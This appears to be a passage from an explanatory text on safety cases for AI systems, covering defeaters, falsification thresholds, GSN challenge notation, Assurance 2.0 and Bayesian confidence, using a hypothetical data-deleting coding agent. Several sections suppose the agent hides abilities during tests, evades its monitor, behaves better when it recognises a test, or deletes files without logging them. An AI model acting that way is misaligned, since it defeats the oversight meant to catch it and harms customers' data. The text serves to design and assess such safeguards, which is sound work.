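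The kinds also overlap. Suppose the supplier updates the model after the tests. Goodenough and colleagues treat a similar case, a review of an outdated design, as undermining, but one could equally say that the old results are sound and the inference from them to the new model fails. The choice of label matters little, and the classification is mainly useful as a reminder to check for counter-examples to claims, faults in the evidence, and conditions that inferences depend on.

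### From a vague doubt to a falsifier

Doubts usually start out vague. Bloomfield and colleagues let a reviewer attach a note such as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of a case, but somebody must later investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or make it specific. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that several defeaters in the literature are still vague, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work."

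The requirement to state what would defeat a claim resembles Karl Popper's argument, made in the 1930s, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, a single black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the role of defeaters in an argument to that of falsification in science.

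The comparison isn't exact, because scientists may keep using a bold theory until somebody refutes it, whereas a developer has to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Surviving attempts at refutation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a safety claim. Agent X's claim also concerns a rate, so no number of losses strictly contradicts it, since even a very reliable agent could have a run of bad luck. Popper's answer was that scientists testing statistical claims must decide beforehand which results they will treat as too improbable to be chance.

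Suppose a reviewer writes, "I'm worried that agent X is careless with data." To turn this into a falsifier, the company has to settle four things in advance:

- Observation: a data-loss event as defined in document D, even if an engineer later restores the data.
- Threshold: eight such events.
- Test: an audit of 30,000 tasks, drawn at random from deployment Y over the six months.
- Who looks: an audit team that does not report to the product manager and can inspect the customers' backups as well as the agent's logs.

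The last item is easy to neglect. If the agent deletes a file without recording it, a team that reads only the agent's logs will miss the deletion.

The company should also decide beforehand which excuses it will accept. Rushby discusses a related problem in the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, provided that nobody has encased it in something rigid, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. The company could likewise excuse each loss by saying that the customer had set the permissions wrongly or given a confusing instruction. Some of these excuses will be fair, but if the company can add them afterwards, no result will count against the claim. Rushby wants authors to list their assumptions beforehand, defend the list and stand by it.

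### Choosing the refuting count

The threshold of eight comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 independent tasks produce three losses on average. The actual number depends on luck. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k losses as

e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!

The probabilities for zero to seven losses add up to about 98.8%, which leaves about 1.2% for eight or more. If the true rate is lower than 1 in 10,000, eight or more losses are even less likely. A company that treats eight or more losses as refuting the claim will therefore reject a true claim at most about 1.2% of the time. A threshold of seven would raise this risk to 3.4%, and nine would lower it to 0.4%. The choice depends on how bad it would be to withdraw a good agent compared with keeping a bad one.

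A refuting count can also miss a false claim. The table shows how often the audit would catch agents with different true rates.

| True rate of loss | Average losses in 30,000 tasks | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 6 | 26% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 9 | 68% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 15 | 98% |

An agent that loses data at twice the permitted rate would escape refutation about three times in four. If the audit finds five losses, the company can therefore say that it has not refuted the claim, but not that it has confirmed it. A larger audit would miss fewer such agents. With 300,000 tasks, an agent at the permitted limit would cause 30 losses on average. If 44 or more losses counted as refuting the claim, the risk of a false alarm would be about 1%, and an agent at twice the limit would escape refutation only about 1.3% of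 the time.

The company must also say in advance which tasks it will count. If agent X handles a million tasks a month, six months contain 200 consecutive blocks of 30,000. Even if the agent's loss rate is exactly at the limit, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of these blocks contains eight or more losses. A critic who could choose the block afterwards would therefore nearly always find a refutation, and the company could always find a block with few losses. The auditors can still stop early if they find an eighth loss, because the remaining tasks can't lower the count.

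The calculation assumes that losses are independent, which may be false. Suppose losses come from a faulty clean-up script that spoils four consecutive tasks whenever it runs. The average could still be three losses in 30,000 tasks, but the chance of eight or more losses in an unbroken block would rise to about 17%. Drawing the tasks at random from the whole six months mostly solves this, because the auditors would rarely pick two tasks from the same incident. It wouldn't help with a single huge incident, since an outage that spoiled 2,000 tasks would put about ten of them in the sample. The company would presumably want to know about such an outage anyway.

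A more serious drawback of a live audit is that it detects losses only after they have happened. It covers 1 task in 200, so eight losses in the sample suggest around 1,600 across the deployment. The company therefore also needs falsifiers it can check before release. For example, the sub-claim about database work sets a limit of 5 losses in 100,000 tasks. An agent at that limit would cause four losses on average in 80,000 test tasks, and would have about a 0.8% chance of causing ten or more. Ten or more losses in testing would therefore refute the sub-claim before any customer was exposed.

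### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers build the whole safety argument around reasons for doubt. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University, turned this idea into a method for safety cases, now known as eliminative argumentation. In their view, a successful test adds confidence only when somebody can say which reason for doubt it removes.

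Their main example is the keypad of a medical device. One of the claims is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs with no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues then look for ways in which this evidence could mislead, and arrive at six:

- The experts reviewed an old design.
- The review process was deficient.
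- The logs were inaccurate.
- There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials were atypical.
- The conditions of use were atypical.

In the example, argument and evidence eliminate the first four doubts but not the last two. Goodenough and colleagues write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six". They stress that this isn't a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. 0|6 means no confidence in the claim, and 6|6 means total confidence.

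The count leaves out doubts that nobody thought of. A lazy team that identifies two doubts and eliminates both reaches 2|2, or total confidence, while a careful team that identifies twenty and eliminates eighteen reaches only 18|20, even though the careful team probably knows far more about its system.

Goodenough and colleagues accept that one can always find more doubts, but reply that this is true of any safety case. At some point people decide they have considered enough, and eliminative argumentation lets reviewers see that decision. They also list incompleteness as a doubt. In the keypad case, one undercutting defeater is that the team may not have identified every relevant design error. Rushby answers the worry about "unknown unknowns" in much the same way, saying that a safety case's author should claim that the list is complete and support this with evidence about the search, such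 as the method used, the care taken and how well the method has worked in the past.

This is a good reply for keypads, since engineers have decades of experience with how people misread them. It is much weaker for a coding agent, because nobody has a long record of whether searches found the important problems. Rushby himself writes that assurance requires people to be able to know and enumerate the possibilities, and that machine learning challenges this. The objection therefore holds against using the count to measure confidence, though the list of remaining doubts is still useful. Goodenough and colleagues seem to agree in part, since they say the total is "not so interesting" and the remaining doubts matter most.

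A company could roughly estimate how many doubts it has missed by having two teams search independently, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts about agent X and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all the doubts. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. The estimate is probably too low, because a doubt that is hard for one team to think of is likely to be hard for the other.

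The count also gives every doubt the same weight. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a hypothetical example in which refuting one defeater raises confidence in a claim by 0.08 and refuting another by only 0.03. *Assurance 2.0* ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number. Authors can also change the count by rewording. "The users were atypical" could become five separate doubts about age, eyesight, training, language and tiredness, and a team that eliminated all five would appear to have made five times as much progress.

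Even so, the method may change how engineers think. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who prepares the case to argue that the system is unsafe. Confirmation bias then helps the engineer find problems. This benefit is plausible and doesn't depend on the count.

### Finding and recording defeaters

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 relied on some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant's organisation had already written safety cases for several releases of its product when it tried looking for doubts systematically. It found about 25 problems it had never noticed, and could not easily fix around 12 of them.

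The figure of 12 out of 19 probably overstates how common the practice is, because Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks. The 25 problems come from one person's recollection, and another careful, ordinary review might have found some of them too. Still, the organisation had considered these cases finished, so the search was clearly worthwhile.

The participants also reported that nobody knew when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas some other safety methods have criteria for when an analysis is complete. They disagreed about whether to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case, because these might reassure an experienced reviewer but alarm an inexperienced one. Ordinary claims could often be reworded as defeaters, and a case full of such defeaters might inspire more confidence than it deserved.

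To help decide when to stop looking for defeaters, Rushby advises screening each proposed one for relevance and recording why the team rejected any that it did, so that the next reviewer doesn't raise them again. This saves time, but relevance is still a matter of judgement. For agent X, a practical rule might be to stop when two successive outside reviewers find nothing that would change the decision to deploy.

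Gohar and colleagues propose a standard form, the Defeater Card, for recording what a team finds. The table lists its fields, with invented entries for the faulty scoring program.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for agent X |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | DL-07; scoring; evidence-based; version 1; 12 December; open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | Results report for suite T; program overlooks emptied tables; found while checking 50 runs by hand |
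| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or impact | The count of losses depends on this program; authors assumed that losses remove whole tables; high |
| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | No tools; one database engineer |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the life cycle | Agent deletes rows but keeps the table; frequency unknown; testing |
| Where? | Component, operational context | Scoring program; database tasks |
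| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Compare table contents before and after; try this on 20 planted losses; does not detect leaks; leaks need a separate check |

The card also has space for further comments, where reviewers can keep a record of the argument over the defeater.

Gohar and colleagues based the card on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and their own experience. They then filled in cards for a small drone and a program made of DNA molecules, and published twelve more covering seven systems. The drone's original safety argument rested on the assumption that combining several sensors made detection of other aircraft more reliable. The card adds that badly calibrated sensors can instead produce errors that reinforce one another, and that in two of eight test flights a drop in confidence delayed the drone's evasive manoeuvres.

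These case studies show that somebody who knows the card well can fill it in. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so it's unclear whether the card would help other engineers find more defeaters or help reviewers make better decisions. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. A standard form might encourage this, because a large set of completed cards looks impressive.

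The card also lacks a field for the result that would decide whether the defeater holds. A team could complete every field, including those for a trigger and for monitoring, without saying how many losses would confirm the defeater. Adding a threshold and a deadline would make the card record a falsifier.

### Claims that resist falsification

Some safety claims are hard to test in this way. Suppose the company wants to claim that agent X has no hidden ability to evade its monitor. This is falsifiable in Popper's sense, since a single demonstration would refute it. But no failed search can refute the opposing claim, that the agent has such an ability and nobody has yet brought it out, because a critic can always say that the testers should have tried another prompt.

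In practice, the search may be unable to find the ability even if it exists. A failed search is no evidence either way if the agent would hide the ability during tests, as with the low scores in the cyber inability template.

Rushby distinguishes "graduated" from "noetic" defeat. Graduated defeat comes from incomplete evidence, as all testing is, and a team can manage it by gathering more. Noetic defeat means that something is wrong with the whole basis of the evidence, for example because the team tested the wrong software. Deliberate underperformance is noetic, so more tests of the same kind would not make the claim any more credible.

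The company could instead test how well the search works by training copies of the agent to have a hidden ability, mixing them with ordinary copies, and seeing whether a team that doesn't know which is which can pick them out. If the team misses half of the altered copies, its failure to find anything in agent X is weak evidence. If it finds all of them, the evidence is stronger, although a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in training. The company can then make a narrower claim, such as "Team R, with 400 hours and permission to retrain the agent, did not get it to evade the monitor." This claim has an obvious falsifier, but connecting it to the original claim requires a side-warrant, which should state how well the team did on the altered copies.

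Claims about very rare disasters are hard to falsify for a different reason. At a rate of 1 in 10 million per year, the limit for the imaginary model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, three events would be expected in 30 million years of operation. Nobody can wait for enough events to refute the claim, and even one would be a catastrophe. Developers have to look for falsifiers of the supporting sub-claims instead, such as a safeguard that fails in drills more often than the case allows, or a near miss of a kind that the case treats as impossible.

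It is often better to replace a claim that is hard to test with one that is easier to test. The company may never be able to show that agent X couldn't evade its monitor. It can instead keep the customers' backups in a system for which the agent has no credentials, and claim that nothing the agent does with its permitted tools can delete them. An outside tester with the same tools could try to refute that claim in an afternoon.

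## Counterclaims and how an argument records them

If an outside tester manages to delete a customer's backup, the company has to attach that result to the claim it casts doubt on, or people will go on relying on the claim. Objections to a safety case range from a hunch to a complete rival argument, and the record should show what kind each objection is.

### Doubts, counterclaims and counter-cases

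A doubt, such as "Suite T looks too easy", is an objection that nobody has investigated. Bloomfield and colleagues treat it as a defeater with no argument beneath it. A doubt becomes a counterclaim when somebody makes it specific and supports it, for example by comparing 500 live database tasks with 500 from the suite and finding that the live ones change four times as many tables. The company then has to find a fault in the comparison or explain why the number of tables doesn't matter.

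A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. It has its own top claim, sub-claims and evidence. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, a critic doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous, only that the developer's evidence doesn't establish that it is safe. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes a similar "return argument", built separately from the main one, and suggests that assessors, customers, regulators or accident investigators could build their own. The external review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) developed three counter-cases against a published Google DeepMind argument.

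A counter-case can succeed where separate counterclaims fail. Suppose tests put agent X's rate of losing data by mistake at 2 in 100,000, against a limit of 5. One critic shows that the scoring program misses a third of all losses. Another shows that live tasks cause 1.5 times as many losses as test tasks, and a third shows that the agent loses 1.5 times as much data when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Each effect alone raises the estimate to 3, so the company could answer each critic by pointing out that the rate is still below the limit. But if the three effects are independent, together they multiply the rate by about 3.4 and bring it to nearly 7.

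### The challenge notation in GSN

Some older GSN diagrams record objections with a "problem" symbol, a rectangle that differs from an ordinary goal only in its colour or shading. SCSC now discourages it. Version 3 of the standard introduced a fuller notation, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects with criticism of biased safety cases by the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. It works as follows:

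- A "challenges" link is a dashed line with an open arrowhead. It runs from a goal or a solution to whatever it challenges, which may be any element, including a context or an assumption, or any link, including another challenge.
- A counter goal is a claim against part of the case. It has the same rectangle as any other goal, and SCSC labels it CG.
- A counter solution is a reference to evidence against part of the case. It has the usual circle and the label CSn.
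- A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated.

A critic has to attach a challenge to the part of the argument that is at fault. SCSC gives the example of an argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because they are travelling at 80 mph. If the road is private, the speed reading is still correct, and the fault lies in the inference. Similarly, if agent X takes more care when it recognises a test, the results report (Sn1) and the claim about suite T (G2) may both be accurate. The challenge belongs on the arrow between G1 and G2. Challenging Sn1 would lead the company to repeat the tests, which wouldn't fix the inference.

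When a goal has several sub-goals, GSN treats the arrows to them as a single inference, so a critic can't challenge one arrow on its own. A critic who thinks the list of four causes of data loss is incomplete has to challenge the strategy that explains the division into sub-goals. If the author left the strategy out, the critic must first add one.

The word "undercutting" has two meanings in the standard. The chapter on reviewing arguments uses it roughly as Pollock did, for an attack on an inference. The guidance on challenges uses it for any challenge that cites evidence directly, and uses "rebuttal" for a challenge made through a counter goal. SCSC acknowledges the mismatch and intends to resolve it in the next version. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which uses the notation to review assurance cases automatically, adopts the definitions from the guidance on challenges.

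### Three states of a challenge

In the small diagram for agent X, G1 rests on G2, which rests on Sn1. A database engineer suspects that the program that scored the tests misses some losses.

**Open.** The engineer adds counter goal CG1, "The program that scored the results report does not notice emptied tables", and draws a dashed arrow from it to Sn1. CG1 carries a hollow diamond because it has no support yet, and Sn1 has no cross. Under the standard's definition, Sn1 is now in doubt, and the challenge is complete only when somebody has supported it with evidence. However, SCSC's worked example follows a process in which drawing a challenge is enough to defeat the target until somebody answers it. The company should therefore state which process it follows. *OntoGSN* (2025), a formal model of the notation for use in software, avoids the ambiguity with two flags. "In doubt" prompts the developer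 to check an element, while "defeated" requires revising everything connected to it.

**Successful.** The engineer plants 20 losses in a set of test runs. In 8 of the 20, the agent empties a table without removing it, and the program misses all 8. The report on this experiment becomes counter solution CSn1, beneath CG1. The engineer removes the diamond and puts a cross over Sn1.

A counterclaim can itself be defeated. A colleague then discovers that the engineer ran the experiment on version 2 of the scoring program, but the scores in the results report came from version 3. The build record that shows this becomes CSn2. Its dashed arrow points to the link between CG1 and CSn1, because the experiment was accurate but tested the wrong version. That link gets a cross, which leaves CG1 without evidence. The team may now cross out the challenge to Sn1 and remove the cross from Sn1.

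This last step is called reinstatement. Sn1 regains only the standing it had before the challenge, because nobody has yet tested version 3 with planted losses.

It is easy to forget to remove the cross that marks an element as defeated once that element has been reinstated. *Dialectic Extension*, the documentation for a tool that draws GSN diagrams from text, gives SCSC's worked example before and after the replies to the challenges. In the later version, two goals are still marked "defeated" even though they are reinstated in SCSC's account.

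A weak reply can also reinstate a claim that ought to stay in doubt. In an example from SCSC, an author uses a structured brainstorm to argue that "All threats have been identified". One challenge is that brainstorming is a poor approach, and another is that a specific threat is missing from the author's register. The author defeats the first by citing standards that recommend brainstorming, and dismisses the second because the threat is unrealistic in the system's environment. Neither reply is very convincing, because standards can recommend a method that still misses threats, and the unrealistic threat may be missing from the register because nobody thought of it.

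### What happens to the claims above

When Sn1 falls, G2 loses its only evidence and G1 loses its only sub-claim, although both claims may still be true. If a claim has several supports, the effect of losing one depends on how those supports combine.

The four claims that divide G1 by cause support it jointly, since all four limits have to hold. If a counterclaim shows that the true rate for overreach is 1.5 in 100,000, against a limit of 1, G1 loses its support even if the other three claims hold. The company might still repair the argument without changing the agent, by raising the overreach limit to 2 and showing that mistakes stay below 4 instead of 5.

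A claim can also have alternative supports, each sufficient on its own. The company claims that agent X can't delete recent backups because the agent has no credentials for the backup system, and because that system refuses all deletions for 30 days. A tester then finds a working password in a configuration file. The 30-day lock still supports the claim, but nothing else would if the lock failed, so the company now needs to examine the lock much more closely.

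The core notation draws supports that are needed together in the same way as supports that are each enough on their own. The rule about indivisible inferences suggests that support is always joint. Yet SCSC also discusses a goal with three supports, such as arguments from the product, the development process and experience in the field. When one fails, an expert judges the goal to be still valid but weaker, which also weakens every claim that relies on it. SCSC leaves such decisions to experts and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. It would be safer for the author to write down beforehand whether each support is enough on its own, because a team that wants to release its product will be tempted to decide that it never needed a support it has lost.

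*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example safety case that combines an inability argument, inherited from Google DeepMind, with an argument from oversight and other safeguards. One open defeater is that an AI system might use strategies with no human analogue, so comparing it with skilled humans could understate the risk. According to the paper, many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone but are less serious here because the case relies heavily on control. The paper also acknowledges strong reasons for removing the inability branch. That seems right, because a branch that could fail without changing the conclusion mainly makes the argument look better supported than it is.

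Doubt can spread downwards as well. If document D defines data loss too narrowly, the tests beneath it may all be sound and still establish the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think no rule for deciding which parts need changing would be uncontested, so their method passes doubt only upwards.

### Defeaters of defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 leaves less to judgement. Each claim is true, false or unsupported, and an ordinary defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported unless somebody shows that the defeater is false. Every claim that depends on the affected claim then becomes unsupported too, usually including the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "open" while it contains any defeater, even a vague, uninvestigated doubt, that the developers have neither refuted nor accepted as a residual doubt.

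Developers can answer a defeater with a second-level defeater, but it must do more than contradict the first. If the engineer claims that the program misses emptied tables, attaching "No, it doesn't" achieves nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues usually want the reply to dispute a particular claim in the argument that supports the defeater.

The reply may also have to address several grounds for a counterclaim at once. In the example of the newly installed light, a critic objects that the bulb, the switch or the wiring might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED rules out the first possibility, but either of the others is enough to sustain the objection, so the claim that the light is OK remains unsupported.

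According to their general account, a well-supported second-level defeater refutes the original one. But under their stricter detailed rules, an ordinary second-level defeater, even a true one, only makes the original defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it affects. To restore the claim, the developer needs either evidence that directly contradicts the original defeater or an "exact defeater", which states the precise opposite of the original and has its own support.

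The two systems can therefore reach different verdicts on the same facts:

| Situation | GSN version 3 | Assurance 2.0, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attaches a bare doubt to a claim | In doubt or defeated, depending on the team's process | Unsupported |
| The critic's evidence collapses, but nobody shows that the critic is wrong | The team may reinstate the claim | Still unsupported |
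| One of several supports falls | An expert decides whether the claim above survives | The claim above is unsupported, unless the author declared the supports to be alternatives |
| A well-supported counterclaim states the exact opposite of a claim | Defeated | False if the author marks it as an exact defeater, otherwise unsupported |

The case of the collapsed evidence matters most for agent X. The build record removes the engineer's grounds for CG1, but it doesn't show that version 3 notices emptied tables. A GSN team could reinstate Sn1 that afternoon, but under the detailed rules of Assurance 2.0, G2 would stay unsupported until somebody tested version 3 on planted losses and it found them.

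The stricter verdict is better here, because the developer has to show that the system is safe and the missing experiment would be cheap. But the strict rules also let anyone who can edit the case block it with a vague remark, and a company that receives hundreds of such remarks may start dismissing them unread. When Bloomfield and colleagues published the rules in 2024, their software did not yet support the reasoning about refutation, so users would have had to apply that part by hand. A team that prefers GSN could adopt the same default by treating any challenged claim as unsupported until a named person records why the claim is still supported.

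### Keeping or hiding resolved challenges

Once the company has settled a challenge, it can keep the challenge on the diagram, hide it or delete it. Deleting it is the worst choice, because outsiders then couldn't tell whether the company had looked for problems. SCSC values the record of challenges as an audit trail of the decisions behind the argument.

Keeping everything on the diagram soon makes it hard to read. SCSC's worked example in the GSN standard begins with 17 elements, and adding four challenges and replies to three of them brings in another 12. Old challenges can also confuse readers. If the company repairs the scoring program because of CG1, CG1 is no longer true of the current program, and a new reader may wonder why it is there. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a note that describes the original problem and how the developers resolved it.

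They also quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Some people think evaluators should review the finished argument independently of its developers, and a page full of the company's replies could steer their judgement. Others want to see that the developers considered contrary views. The tool for Assurance 2.0 can hide or reveal defeaters, and SCSC suggests version control, a separate module or layers in the drawing for the same purpose.

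Reviewers of agent X could first read the argument with the resolved challenges hidden and write down their own objections, then read the record of those challenges. This would keep their first reading independent. It would also test how well the company searched for objections, because the company probably missed any serious objection that isn't in the record.

Unresolved challenges should stay visible. A finished GSN diagram uses the same symbols for a residual doubt the company has accepted and a challenge it forgot, so the company should label each accepted doubt with a name, a date and a reason. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists its defeaters and their statuses in a table, and cautions that an open entry is not evidence that the case will fail. This is fair, but whoever decides on deployment Y also needs to know which open entries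 would stop it if true.

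## Weighing evidence and combining confidence

A claim with no open challenges may still rest on weak evidence. The company has to judge how strongly each result supports the claim above it, and how much confidence the results justify together.

### Weighing a single result

Suppose the company claims that agent X can't evade its monitor, and an outside team spends a week trying to make it do so and fails. If the claim is true, the team has, say, a 90% chance of reporting no evasion, rather than 100%, because testers occasionally mistake a logging fault for an evasion. How strongly the report supports the claim also depends on how probable the same report would be if the claim were false. If the team would miss a real ability to evade the monitor 30% of the time, a report of no evasion is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false.

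By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the report are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Someone who started at a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 3 to 1, which is 75%. Someone who started at 10%, or 1 to 9, ends at 3 to 9, which is 25%.

Now suppose agent X may be hiding its ability. The team might then have an 80% chance of getting a clean report even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the same clean report raises confidence in the claim from 50% to only 53%.

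The company can estimate how often the team would miss a real ability by planting hidden abilities in copies of the agent. If the team misses the planted ability in 6 of 20 copies, 30% is a reasonable estimate of the miss rate, at least for planted abilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend judging evidence with "confirmation measures", which express how far a piece of evidence should move belief in a claim. One of them comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

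Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Here C is the claim, ¬C is its negation, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. With base-10 logarithms, the clean report scores 0.48 if the agent isn't hiding anything and 0.05 if it may be hiding something. A score of zero means the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative score means it counts against the claim.

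When experts are asked how probable the claim is after seeing the evidence, their answer may be high only because they already believed the claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers in which a program passes its tests and confidence that it is correct reaches 99.5%. The same assumptions imply that confidence was already 98.5% before the tests. A correct program would have passed 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time, so the ratio is again only about 3.

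The weak point in the example is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether the program has passed. It does the same job as agent X's scoring program. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the developers run the tests only after a separate check shows that the specification is easy to test against, which makes a faulty oracle less likely. An incorrect program now passes 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

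A second piece of evidence is worth most when it differs from the first. If E₁ is the first result and E₂ the second, confidence in the claim grows by a factor of

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the first clean report has raised confidence in the claim about agent X to 75%, and a second team repeats the same attacks. The second team would probably also miss an ability that the first team missed, say 90% of the time. Since a clean report is also 90% probable if the claim is true, the factor is 1 and confidence stays at 75%. If the second team instead uses new methods that would miss the ability only 30% of the time, the overall probability of a clean report is 0.75. The factor is then 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and confidence rises to 90%.

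Evidence can also be accurate but support a different claim from the one the company needs. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that during the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes returning from combat and asked statisticians where to add armour. The fuselage had more holes per square foot (1.73) than the engines (1.11), but the count included only planes that had returned. Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. The company could make a similar mistake with Agent X's log if the tasks in which the agent does the most damage crash before the log records them.

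### What clean tests can establish

Suppose agent X completes 30,000 test tasks without losing any data. If its true loss rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of seeing no losses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% at a loss rate of 1 in 10,000, and lower at higher rates. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate on such tasks is below about 1 in 10,000. When no task loses data, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks.

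The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would complete the run without a loss at most about 5% of the time. The probability that agent X meets its limit also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

The same rule supplies a missing step in the claim about database work. If agent X loses no data in 80,000 database tasks from suite T, its data-loss rate on such tasks is below about 3.7 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, which is within the limit of 5 in 100,000.

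Even an agent that loses data at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a loss. If the company decides in advance to tolerate one loss, it needs about 47,400 tasks to reach the same conclusion. Under the earlier rule, eight or more losses in 30,000 tasks refute the claim, while one to seven neither refute nor support it at this level of confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, that the scoring works and that the tests resemble real use. If the 30,000 tasks are 3,000 tasks run ten times each, and each task always ends the same way, the company has shown only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the scoring misses losses or live tasks are harder than the tests, the upper limit on the rate rises, as the estimate did in the counter-case against agent X's rate of mistakes. If agent X behaves differently whenever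 it recognises a test, the run sets no upper limit on the rate in live use.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the requirement that an airliner's systems fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. Engineers would therefore need to test the system for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years.

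Aircraft makers avoid this because they already have grounds for confidence in the software before testing it. If careful design and analysis have made them 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of testing without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will be free of failures too. The makers also don't need assurance for the whole fleet's lifetime on the first day. They can start with a few aircraft for a few months and use that experience to justify further flights. With both advantages, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

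The company can copy the gradual start. If it limits agent X to 30,000 live tasks at first, a loss rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause about three losses before anyone decided whether to expand. It can't easily copy the prior confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby say requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, because nobody understands a large language model that well.

### Combining confidence in several claims

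Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two sub-claims can be false together, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up to 50%. It is 95% if the sub-claims are either all true or all false, for example because each is false only if the same scoring program is faulty. These limits are known as Fréchet bounds.

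When all the sub-claims are needed, shared weaknesses therefore make it more likely that every one is true. But when any one support would be enough, they make it less likely that at least one holds, as with the access controls and the monitor that both relied on one login service.

Assurance 2.0 originally had two rules for combining confidence from the evidence up to the top claim. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each part (1 minus the confidence) to give a lower limit on confidence in the claim, which holds whether or not the parts are independent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of the cyber inability template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim rested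 on three sub-claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and that it shuts the system down within one more day.

Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9 to the evidence for each sub-claim and four side-warrants, seven parts in all. The product rule then gave about 17% confidence in the claim. The other rule subtracts the total doubt from 1. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the result was negative, and they rounded it up to zero. To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and a full safety case has many more than seven. Such confidence is hard to justify when one of the parts is a forecast that executives will switch off a profitable product.

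Both rules also penalise thorough arguments, because every extra sub-claim with any doubt lowers the combined confidence and deleting a branch of the argument raises it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this in 2024 and relied on human judgement to correct for it. By the end of 2025 they no longer recommended either rule for general use.

In their replacement, the formula depends on why the claim has several sub-claims. The table shows their results for three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

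| How the sub-claims relate | Formula | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of 90%, 89% and 95%, where the last two assume that the earlier sub-claims are true | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
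| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the possible problems | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the formula, the same three numbers can therefore justify anything from serious doubt to near certainty. An author who wants a high figure has many ways to get one, so the reason for choosing a formula needs at least as much scrutiny as the numbers.

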